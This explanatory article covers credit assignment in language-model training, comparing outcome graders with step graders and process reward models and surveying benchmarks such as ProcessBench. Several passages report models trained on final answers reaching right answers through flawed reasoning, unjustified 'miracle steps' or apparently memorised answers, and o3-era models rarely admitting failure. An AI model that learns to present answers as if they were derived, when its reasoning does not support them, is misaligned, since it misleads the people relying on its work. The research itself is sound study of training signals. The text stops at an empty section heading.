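# Credit assignment when step graders disagree with final answers

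## What do step graders and outcome graders judge?

In language model training, credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a written solution deserve reward or blame for its outcome. It arises because current models reason in writing before they answer. A grader can check the final answer or each step of the reasoning. The two checks usually agree, but when they don't, a developer has to decide which result to train on. Most research on the question uses mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer, while checking a step written in ordinary language takes a person or another model.

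### The trace and its two graders

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Given a mathematics problem, the model writes out its working and then a final answer, which together are called the trace. Writing out the working helps the model answer correctly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a small model solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote a solution first, but 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer straight away.

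What counts as one step is a convention. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to start each step on a new line, and most later work also splits traces at line breaks. Short traces have perhaps five to nine steps, but those of reasoning models can be far longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, an American math competition.

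An outcome grader checks only whether the final answer is right. In the simplest version, a program finds the answer in the trace and compares it with a key, after converting both to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same number. Harder problems have answers such as intervals, equations and whole expressions, which need more complex checks. A computer algebra system may subtract one expression from the other to see whether the result is zero, or a second language model may decide whether two answers mean the same thing. These checks make mistakes, but they take so little compute that a developer can run them millions of times.

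A step grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, judges each step of the trace. Its verdict depends on the definition of a correct step, which varies among researchers. Many step graders stop at the first error, because a later step that reasons properly from a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong.

### Reward models

When a model is given a new problem, there is no answer key or annotator to grade its work, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the grader would have decided.

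An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels. For theirs, Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 such labels across 75,000 solutions. The trained PRM gives a probability p that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

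score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where T is the number of steps. Five steps at 0.95 each score about 0.77. If one of the five drops to 0.10, the solution scores about 0.08, so a single doubtful step is enough to sink it.

ORMs and PRMs can both score a solution at many points, but their scores estimate different things. The ORMs in both of these studies learned to predict, after every token, whether the solution would end in the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first close comparison of the two approaches, explains the difference. Partway through a solution, its ORM estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and its PRM estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct. A strong model may recover from a bad step, and a weak one may make a mistake after a good start,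 so the two scores can differ even if both reward models are perfect.

One of the two main uses of reward models is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues usually used N = 100. With their smaller model, results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding an incorrect solution that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

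The other use is in reinforcement learning, where the model writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes solutions with high rewards more likely. A PRM or an ORM can supply the reward. But the answer key is available during training, so the answer check can also supply it, without a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1 learned its mathematics largely this way.

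### A solution that fails at step four

Take a problem from one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples. A farmer got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 yesterday evening. This morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? Suppose a model writes:

1. This morning she got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. Yesterday she got 68 + 82 = 150 gallons.
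3. Altogether she had 150 + 50 = 200 gallons.
4. She sold 200 + 24 = 224 gallons.
5. She earned 224 × $3.50 = $784.

The answer in the key is $616. Step four adds the leftover milk instead of subtracting it, and step five correctly multiplies the resulting wrong number. The outcome grader returns one verdict for the whole trace, "wrong". From that verdict alone, a developer knows that something went wrong but not where. A step grader that looks for the first error has six possible verdicts (an error at any of the five steps, or none), and here it returns step four.

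Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe credit assignment as attributing outcomes to the reasoning steps responsible for them. The crudest method is to spread the verdict on the final answer evenly across the solution. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, does this when the answer is the only source of reward, giving every token the same share of credit or blame. In the milk problem, this penalises three good steps along with the bad one. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter traces.

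Outcome grading can work because training uses many traces. Suppose some solutions to the milk problem subtract the 24 and others add it, and only those that subtract succeed. Rewards for steps one to three in the successful solutions offset the penalties on the same steps in the failed ones, but no rewards offset the penalties on the addition. This requires enough successful solutions for comparison. Lightman and colleagues point out that on hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the learner gains very little from one more "wrong" label.

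### Where the graders conflict

Both graders reject the trace above. Crossing the two verdicts gives four cases:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step sound** | Both graders accept | **Conflict:** the step grader accepts, the outcome grader rejects |
| **At least one step flawed** | **Conflict:** the outcome grader accepts, the step grader rejects | Both graders reject |

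A small change to the milk problem produces the lower-left case. In this version, step three wrongly totals 210 gallons, and step four subtracts 24 to get 176. Both calculations are wrong (210 − 24 is 186), but 176 is the true number of gallons sold, so step five arrives at $616.

In the upper-right case, every step passes but the final answer is marked wrong, even though sound steps should lead to a correct answer. The answer key may be wrong, or the checker may fail to recognise a correct answer. For example, a program that compares strings exactly would reject "616.00" when the key has "616". The step grader may also have missed an error.

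Flawed steps behind a right answer are the more worrying conflict, because they are harder to catch. Anyone with an answer key can filter out traces that end in a wrong answer, but finding the badly reasoned traces among the rest requires reading them. Uesato and colleagues made this argument when they chose what to measure. They reported the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step, which they called the trace error rate, separately from the share of wrong answers. Their example was teaching, where a pupil needs the correct route to the answer as well as the answer.

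These errors also get into training. An ORM learns from them as examples of correct work, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021, and RLVR gives them full reward. The usual test of a reward model won't expose them either, because best-of-N studies generally count a selected solution as a success if its final answer is right.

### The problem sets

Four collections of problems come up again and again in this research, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

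Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems like the one about milk. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them.

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, rated for difficulty from 1 to 5. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

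*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 mathematics and physics problems, about a third from competitions and the rest at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam. More than half include images and most are in Chinese, so far fewer suit text-only work in English. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) counts 674 competition mathematics problems in the set that are in English, need no image and have a final answer to check.

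The hardest of the four is Omni-MATH, with 4,428 competition problems rated for difficulty from 0 to 10. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) found the answers too varied to grade with fixed rules, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare them with the answer key. Its verdicts matched human judges' 98% of the time.

Which benchmarks count as "hard" changes as models improve. OpenAI's o1-mini had the top score in the original Omni-MATH results in 2024, at 60.5%. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that frontier models scored as high as 91% without help from worked solutions. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* dropped GSM8K because the models it tested already scored close to the maximum. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the AIME and on HMMT, another competition, and concludes that final-answer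 contests no longer separate the best models. It still finds them useful for evaluating smaller models and new training methods, and research on step grading mostly uses smaller models.

### ProcessBench

To compare step graders, researchers need traces in which someone has already found the errors. The most common source is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from the four problem sets: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other sets. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Up to five annotators checked each one, and three had to agree. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement.

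The grader under test gets a problem and a solution divided into steps. It must identify the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. A general language model can do this from a written instruction. A PRM needs a rule for turning its scores into a verdict, which is usually to pick the first step it classifies as incorrect. If the PRM gives only a score, the evaluator must also choose the threshold below which a step counts as an error, and this choice affects the result.

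Scoring starts with two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step. (Being one step off earns nothing.) The other is the share of fully correct solutions in which it reports no error. The final score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a grader can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A grader that always reports "no error" gets 100% on the correct solutions, 0% on the flawed ones and an F1 of 0. Some models come close to this. On the GSM8K part, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 was 26.8, whereas an ordinary average would have been 57.8. On the MATH part, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reported errors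 far too often. It accepted only 2.7% of the correct solutions, so its F1 was 5.1 even though it located 41.9% of the errors.

ProcessBench is still in use. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best PRM averages an F1 of 75.8 on the benchmark, the highest of the PRMs it compares, while o1-mini scores 87.9 when given a written instruction.

The benchmark treats the two conflict cases differently. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions in which annotators found no error but the answer was wrong. These were fewer than 1% and came mostly from the two olympiad-level sets. They kept solutions with flawed steps and a right answer, but the benchmark combines these with flawed solutions that have a wrong answer in a single accuracy figure. A grader could therefore get a respectable F1 while doing poorly on the errors that an answer check would miss.

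## What makes a step correct?

Step graders and outcome graders conflict partly because researchers use "correct" for at least two properties of a step, so two graders can return opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some papers use "process reward model" (PRM) for a model that judges whether a step is right, and others for a model that predicts whether the trace will end in the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the second kind a value model. It argues that labeling steps by sampling continuations in effect brings a value model's principles into a PRM.

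### Soundness, value and progress

A step is sound if it is true, or if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. The first condition covers facts that a solver recalls from elsewhere, such as the quadratic formula. If the step gives a reason, the reason must also be valid. Nothing later in the trace can change whether a step is sound.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, divides this property more finely. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the problem, valid if it contains no error of inference, and coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. For example, the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42, even if 42 is the right number. Coherence is the most subjective of the three. In one corpus of science explanations, one research team marked truisms like "A part of something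 is present in that something" as necessary steps, and another marked them as unnecessary.

Step value depends on what happens next. It is the probability that a particular solver, continuing from this step, reaches the right answer:

V(t) = E[R | x, s₁, …, s_t], with the remaining steps sampled from π

Here x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, and π is the solver that writes the rest. R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expectation E[R] is the solver's chance of success from this point. Changing the solver changes this value, even though the text of the step stays the same.

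Progress is the change in value from one step to the next:

A(t) = V(t) − V(t−1)

A step's value is the solver's chance of success after taking it, and its progress is how much it changes that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rewarding Progress* why the two measures can rank steps differently. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position may still have a higher value than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. A search that keeps the highest-value steps will then keep the step that lowered the chance of success.

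Over a whole trace, the gains and losses add up to R − V(0). For a solver that starts with a 60% chance of success, they total +0.40 if it succeeds and −0.60 if it fails. Progress divides the outcome grader's verdict among the steps, so the total always agrees with that verdict, whereas judgments of soundness can disagree with it.

### Four ways to start a quadratic

The table compares four possible first steps for finding the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The roots are 2 and 3, so the answer is 3. The probabilities are invented and assume that the weak solver starts with a 0.60 chance of success and the strong solver with 0.98. Progress is in brackets.

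| First step | Sound? | Value for a weak solver | Value for a strong solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | Yes | 0.90 (+0.30) | 0.99 (+0.01) |
| x(x − 5) = −6 | Yes | 0.40 (−0.20) | 0.98 (0.00) |
| (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0 | No | 0.05 (−0.55) | 0.90 (−0.08) |
| x = 3 because 3 is prime | No | 0.95 (+0.35) | 0.99 (+0.01) |

The correct factoring is a sound step. It helps the weak solver a lot but the strong solver very little, because the strong solver was almost certain to succeed anyway.

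Rewriting the equation as x(x − 5) = −6 is just as sound, but it lowers a weak solver's chances of reaching the right answer. When a product equals zero, one of its factors must be zero. A weak solver may make the common mistake of applying this rule to a product that equals −6 and conclude that x = −6 or x − 5 = −6.

The third step has the signs wrong. A weak solver reads off −2 and −3 and answers −2, but a strong solver might substitute −2 into the original equation, get 20 instead of 0, and go back to fix the signs.

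The last step's reasoning is invalid because being prime has nothing to do with being a root (7 is prime too). But the step gives the right answer, which the weak solver only has to copy, so it has the highest value in its column, above the proper factoring.

Suppose a grader passes every step whose value is above one half. It passes all four steps with the strong solver, but only the correct factoring and the remark about primes with the weak solver. Neither set matches the two sound steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite several studies that make the same general point, that a step can be valid or useful without being both.

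### The published definitions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, introduced a widely used method of labelling steps without human annotators. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is step value, and estimate it by sampling continuations. They argue that reasoning exists to help people or machines reach a well-founded outcome, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. However, they check only whether the answer matches the key, not whether it is well-founded, and "x = 3 because 3 is prime" passes that check easily. They accept that the definition adds some noise to the labels, but found it good enough to train a useful PRM.

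*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the same choice more explicitly. Its PRM has only a probability that the final answer will be right given everything written so far, with no label for whether a step is correct in isolation. This suits a PRM that guides a search, because such a PRM has to score a partial trace before the rest exists.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution. A step is a major mistake if it contains incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The second condition catches steps that contain no false statement. For example, a solver that decides to look only for negative roots makes no false claim, but it must abandon that decision to reach 3. This condition resembles a test of value, but it doesn't depend on a particular solver. The annotator judges whether a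 correct solution is still possible from that step, however likely a given model is to find it. A step still counts as a major mistake if the solver later repairs it, because the repair undoes the step, as when the strong solver fixes (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0.

The remark about primes is harder to judge under this definition. A solver can reach 3 without undoing it, so the verdict depends on what the annotator counts as the step's information. The step passes if that is only "x = 3" and fails if it includes the reason.

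Lightman and colleagues used three labels, which their paper describes in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The labelling instructions are stricter. They require a neutral step to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and to contain only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step must meet the same conditions and also move towards the solution. All other steps are negative. Read literally, the instructions make a correct step negative if its arithmetic is too hard to check.

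On either description, the correct factoring is positive, x(x − 5) = −6 is neutral, and the two unsound steps are negative. The labels separate soundness from progress, although progress here means an annotator's sense of getting closer to the answer, not a change in any solver's probability of reaching it. In an early phase, annotators labelled several alternatives for each step, and the solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. Yet when they combined the PRM's step scores into a score for the whole solution, counting neutral as positive worked best, and this treats x(x − 5) = −6 the same as the factoring.

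ProcessBench has the definition closest to pure soundness. Zheng and colleagues gave annotators four typical kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands an idea or the problem itself;
- completeness errors, where a missing condition or justification affects the validity of the solution.

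The sign error is a mathematical error, and the remark about primes is a logical one. The rewriting passes because usefulness is not on the list. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own expertise beyond these categories and didn't ask them to record which kind of error they had found. The completeness category leaves the most to judgement, since experts can differ on how much justification a solution needs.

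These differences affect any comparison between graders. When a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels is evaluated on ProcessBench, it is tested on a different property from the one it learned. If it accepts a wrong step that a solver usually recovers from, ProcessBench counts this as the PRM's error, even though the PRM may have predicted the step's value perfectly.

### After the first error

Suppose a trace begins with an incorrect factorization, (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, and continues "so the roots are −2 and −3". The second line follows from the first, but it is false. A line that follows from the earlier steps is guaranteed to be true only if those steps are correct. After an error, the "or" in the definition of soundness no longer settles whether such a line is correct.

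Uesato and colleagues chose to count every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. This rule is simple but sometimes harsh. If the next line of the trace correctly computes the discriminant of the original equation, 25 − 24 = 1, it is still labelled incorrect, even though it doesn't use the bad factoring.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first incorrect step. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome labels, and this way the step labels for a wrong solution add only the location of its first mistake. Stopping there also keeps labelling costs down.

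Jia and colleagues label each partial trace, instead of each step, by whether it contains an error anywhere up to that point. They consider a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and they regard the correctness of individual steps after an error as ill-defined. Under their scheme, the label can switch from "no error" to "error" once and never back. Nobody has to decide whether "the roots are −2 and −3" is correct, because the partial trace that ends there already contains a mistake.

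Step value avoids the ambiguity altogether. A solver has some chance of success from any point in any trace, however many mistakes came before.

### Traces that change direction

A first error is a natural stopping point when a solver never looks back. Reasoning models do look back. They try an approach, check it, abandon it and try another. A longer trace for the quadratic might go like this:

1. (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0.
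2. So the larger root is −2.
3. Check: 4 + 10 + 6 = 20, which is not 0, so the signs must be wrong.
4. (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0.
5. The larger root is 3.

If every step after the first error counts as wrong, all five steps fail, including the check that caught the error. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such traces. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is also incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a fresh, error-free approach is correct. With these rules, steps one and two fail and the other three pass.

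Yang and colleagues also tested how existing PRMs handle self-correction. They collected two sets of solutions with right answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the solver made mistakes and then corrected them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the error-free solutions correctly but 88% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork's PRM fell from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's from 79% to 27%. Some of this gap may arise because the test counts a self-corrected solution as correct, whereas a PRM that has learned to reject any solution containing an error should reject it. That explanation fits Math-Shepherd's PRM less well, because its labels came from sampled continuations rather than a first-error rule. Yang and colleagues point to a mismatch between the traces these PRMs were trained on and the long, self-correcting ones they now have to grade.

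Jia and colleagues sketch a different approach, in which the grader judges only the argument that the solver currently stands by. They represent the reasoning as a graph, where each node is a premise or a conclusion and each arrow shows what follows from what. When the solver retracts a claim, its node disappears. After step four, the bad factoring is gone and the remaining argument is sound. A grader can then compare the graph before and after each step to see whether the step added or removed an error. This is a conceptual extension of their method, and they trained their own PRM only on traces without backtracking.

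A third option is to label soundness and usefulness separately. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces averaged about 4,400 tokens, so the team grouped the steps into roughly 16 sections per trace. For each section, annotators recorded whether it contained an error, whether it helped towards the right answer, whether it tried a new strategy and whether it reflected on earlier work. A soundness label alone would capture only the first of these. The annotators marked every section with an error, not just the first. On average, 27% of the reasoning was redundant, and about 68% of the reflections didn't lead to the right answer. These figures probably don't describe typical traces, because the team selected ones likely to contain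 errors, and the models that wrote them (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) are from 2024 and early 2025.

### Should the verdict depend on who continues?

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning, so it shouldn't depend on which model writes the next step. In the invented table, the sign error has a value of 0.05 or 0.90 depending on the solver, but the algebra is equally wrong either way. On this view, value labels contain two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong step because the solver later corrected itself, and a false negative penalises a right step because the solver later failed.

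The dependence on the solver is large enough to matter. Yang and colleagues had two models of similar size label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions by sampling continuations. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. (Some of the mismatch may be sampling noise, since each label rests on a limited number of continuations.)

Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should help a model find right answers, rather than mainly measure mathematical correctness, because the model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. On this view, it makes sense for the label to depend on the solver. Factoring the quadratic helps the weak solver much more than the strong one, and a useful training signal should reflect that.

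They point out that a very strong solver succeeds from almost any point in a solution, so its values barely distinguish one step from another, as in the right-hand column of the table. The values of a very weak solver have the same problem because it fails from almost any point. They recommend measuring progress with a different model from the one being trained, and find that this model can even be the weaker of the two. A step's usefulness to the model being trained therefore can't be defined simply as raising that model's own chance of success, and the developer still has to choose which model's chances to measure.

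The two camps largely want different tools. Xie and colleagues want a grader that finds errors, so they need a label that doesn't change with the solver. Setlur and colleagues want a signal that raises final accuracy, and a sound step that leads nowhere does little for that. These goals conflict over steps like "x = 3 because 3 is prime". This step makes more progress for the weak solver than any other in the table, so a reward for progress encourages it, while a soundness check penalises it. A defender of value can reply that training covers many equations. The larger root of x² − 6x + 8 = 0 is 4, so a solver that has learned to guess primes will lose the reward on that equation. But this correction works only if the training set contains enough equations on which the guess fails, whereas a grader that checks the reason can reject the step on the first equation.

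## How do flawed steps reach right answers?

A flawed step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so Uesato and colleagues expected outcome grading to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than in most fields. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogued the exceptions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers alone, and four annotators then studied its solutions that reached the right answer. The catalogue groups 131 flaws into six types, from harmless slips to answers that appear without justification.

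### Errors that cancel

In the second version of the milk problem, the total was ten gallons too high and the subtraction came out ten gallons too low, so the errors cancelled. Errors also cancel in much harder work. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One solution had the same wrong factor, which could only be 1 or −1, in both halves of a calculation. The final formula multiplied the halves together, so the two copies of the factor always multiplied to 1 and didn't affect the answer.

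A single error can also leave the final answer correct if the question asks for less than the solver worked out. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the solver finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|. They counted 15 flaws of this kind.

Another 22 were invalid methods that happened to give the right answer. A solver might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4, the correct value. The same trick turns 13/36 into 1/6, which is wrong.

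### Errors that the solver repairs

A solver can also notice a mistake and fix it, as in the long trace for the quadratic. Yeadon and colleagues give a real case in which the solution first states that a matrix has rank one, then several steps later derives the correct rank, d, and uses it from there on. A grader that looks for the first error will reject this solution, even though the argument for the answer doesn't use the false claim.

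Long traces contain many errors like this. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a trace serve as premises for later ones, and reports that about 89% of the errors it examined fed into no conclusion. Two models did the mapping, and their results for this figure were within half a percentage point of each other. They agreed much less on how many of the errors fed into a right answer, with one model counting 3.7% and the other 9.2%.

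### Guesses that turn out right

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first n odd numbers. A solver computes 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, notices that the sums are squares, and answers n². The answer is right, but three cases don't prove it. Generalizing from examples can also give a wrong answer, even when there are many of them. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but gives 41² at n = 40.

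Mang and colleagues counted 21 flaws of this type. In one solution, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried a few simple pairs and found that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 worked for n = 1. It then declared this pair the only solution, which was the right answer.

A solver can also guess that a convenient special case is the one that matters. For example, it may assume that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral and calculate its area. In many problems this assumption is true, so the solver gets the right answer without showing that other triangles are smaller. The catalogue has 18 unverified assumptions like this.

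### True claims without a reason

The most common type, with 34 flaws, was an operation whose conditions the solver never checked. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 but loses the root x = 0, because the division is valid only if x isn't zero. If the problem asks for the positive root, the answer is still right, and adding "since x is positive" would have made the step sound.

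Graders disagree most about these gaps, because the solver may have written nothing false. The gaps, the small-case patterns and the unverified assumptions together make up 73 of the 131 flaws, so a grader that doesn't penalize missing justification could accept more than half of them.

### Answers that don't come from the written steps

Sometimes nothing in the written work leads to the right answer. After some confused steps, the solver suddenly writes x = 1003, which is correct. Mang and colleagues call such jumps "miracle steps" and counted 21 of them.

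To find out where the answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers in its original training, though they accept that the evidence is only a correlation. The test also doesn't show that the model could tell which of the 64 answers was right.

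In other solutions, the calculations are correct but the wording is wrong. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get six masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gets the correct answer, 12.

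The answer, twelve, is right, and both multiplications are the ones the problem needs. A program that rechecked only the arithmetic would pass the solution, as an outcome grader does. A step grader that reads the sentences has to fail it, because a day doesn't contain two days. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it is especially bad, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The ProcessBench rates

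Zheng and colleagues provide the best-known measurements of how often right answers rest on flawed steps. Their annotators examined 200 GSM8K solutions with right answers and 500 from each of the three harder sets. Open Qwen and Llama models from 2024 generated the solutions.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With a flawed step | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
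| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K figure rests on only seven flawed solutions, but the increase across the four sets is far too large to be chance. The increase also appeared for every model that wrote solutions, and no model had a notably higher rate than the rest. The rates exclude solutions the annotators couldn't agree on.

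### Why harder problems have higher rates

Only a little of the increase comes from harder problems needing longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps, so their 3.5% rate corresponds to roughly a 0.7% chance of a flaw at each step. With the same chance per step, a nine-step solution would contain a flaw about 6% of the time. Solutions to olympiad-level problems averaged eight or nine steps, but their rates were 32% and 52%.

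A larger part of the explanation may be that sound solutions become rare. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and assume that these all reach the right answer. Let r be the chance that a flawed attempt reaches it anyway. Then:

trace error rate = (1 − s)r / (s + (1 − s)r)

Suppose r is 10% at every level of difficulty. On an easy set where 90% of attempts are sound, about 1% of right answers have flawed steps. On a hard set where only 10% are sound, the rate is 47%. The rate is higher because the hard set has far fewer sound solutions, even though flawed attempts are equally likely to reach the right answer on both sets.

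The value of r also changes, depending on the kind of answer. *ReasoningFlow* gives the example of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where a model can write down a molecule incorrectly and still pick the right option. Olympiad answers are harder to get right by chance, since many are formulas or large numbers. But they are often much easier to guess than to prove. If a problem asks for a largest possible value, a few trials may suggest it, and most of the work is in proving that nothing larger is possible. Outcome grading doesn't penalize a solver for skipping that proof.

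### How much depends on missing justification

ProcessBench counts serious gaps in justification as errors but doesn't record error types, so it is unknown how much of the 51.8% comes from false statements and how much from gaps.

Other teams define errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a plausible claim as an error just because its support is incomplete. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) accept a right answer only if each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. They adopted this stricter rule partly to remove lucky solutions.

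The measured rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers can depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) automatically scored the reasoning of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted any solution scoring below 0.8 as flawed. Between 44% and 63% of the models' right answers on GSM8K had flawed reasoning, while the ProcessBench annotators found 3.5% on problems from the same set. The two studies used different models, but that alone probably does not explain a gap of more than tenfold on grade-school arithmetic.

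### Stronger models in 2025

The models that generated ProcessBench's solutions are now old, and studies of newer ones give very different rates. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems with final answers. Graduate students with experience of mathematics competitions checked the reasoning and counted logical gaps as errors. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of these (49.6%) had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they got 13 answers right, and the annotators judged none of those solutions sound.

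Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) compared proof grades with answer grades more directly in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of 5,062 model-written proofs. The 13 judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. For one part of the study, the team used 112 problems from 2025 contests that mark only the final answer. They kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges decided whether each was a valid proof, under guidelines that allowed minor omissions.

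Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% but reduced o3's by almost 30%, so checking only final answers would have hidden a large difference between the two. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, as in ProcessBench, and geometry had the highest rate of any subject.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 generated all but five of those.

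To find problems that strong models would also answer correctly with flawed reasoning, Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since the team chose the questions to provoke this failure.

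### Slips and fatal errors

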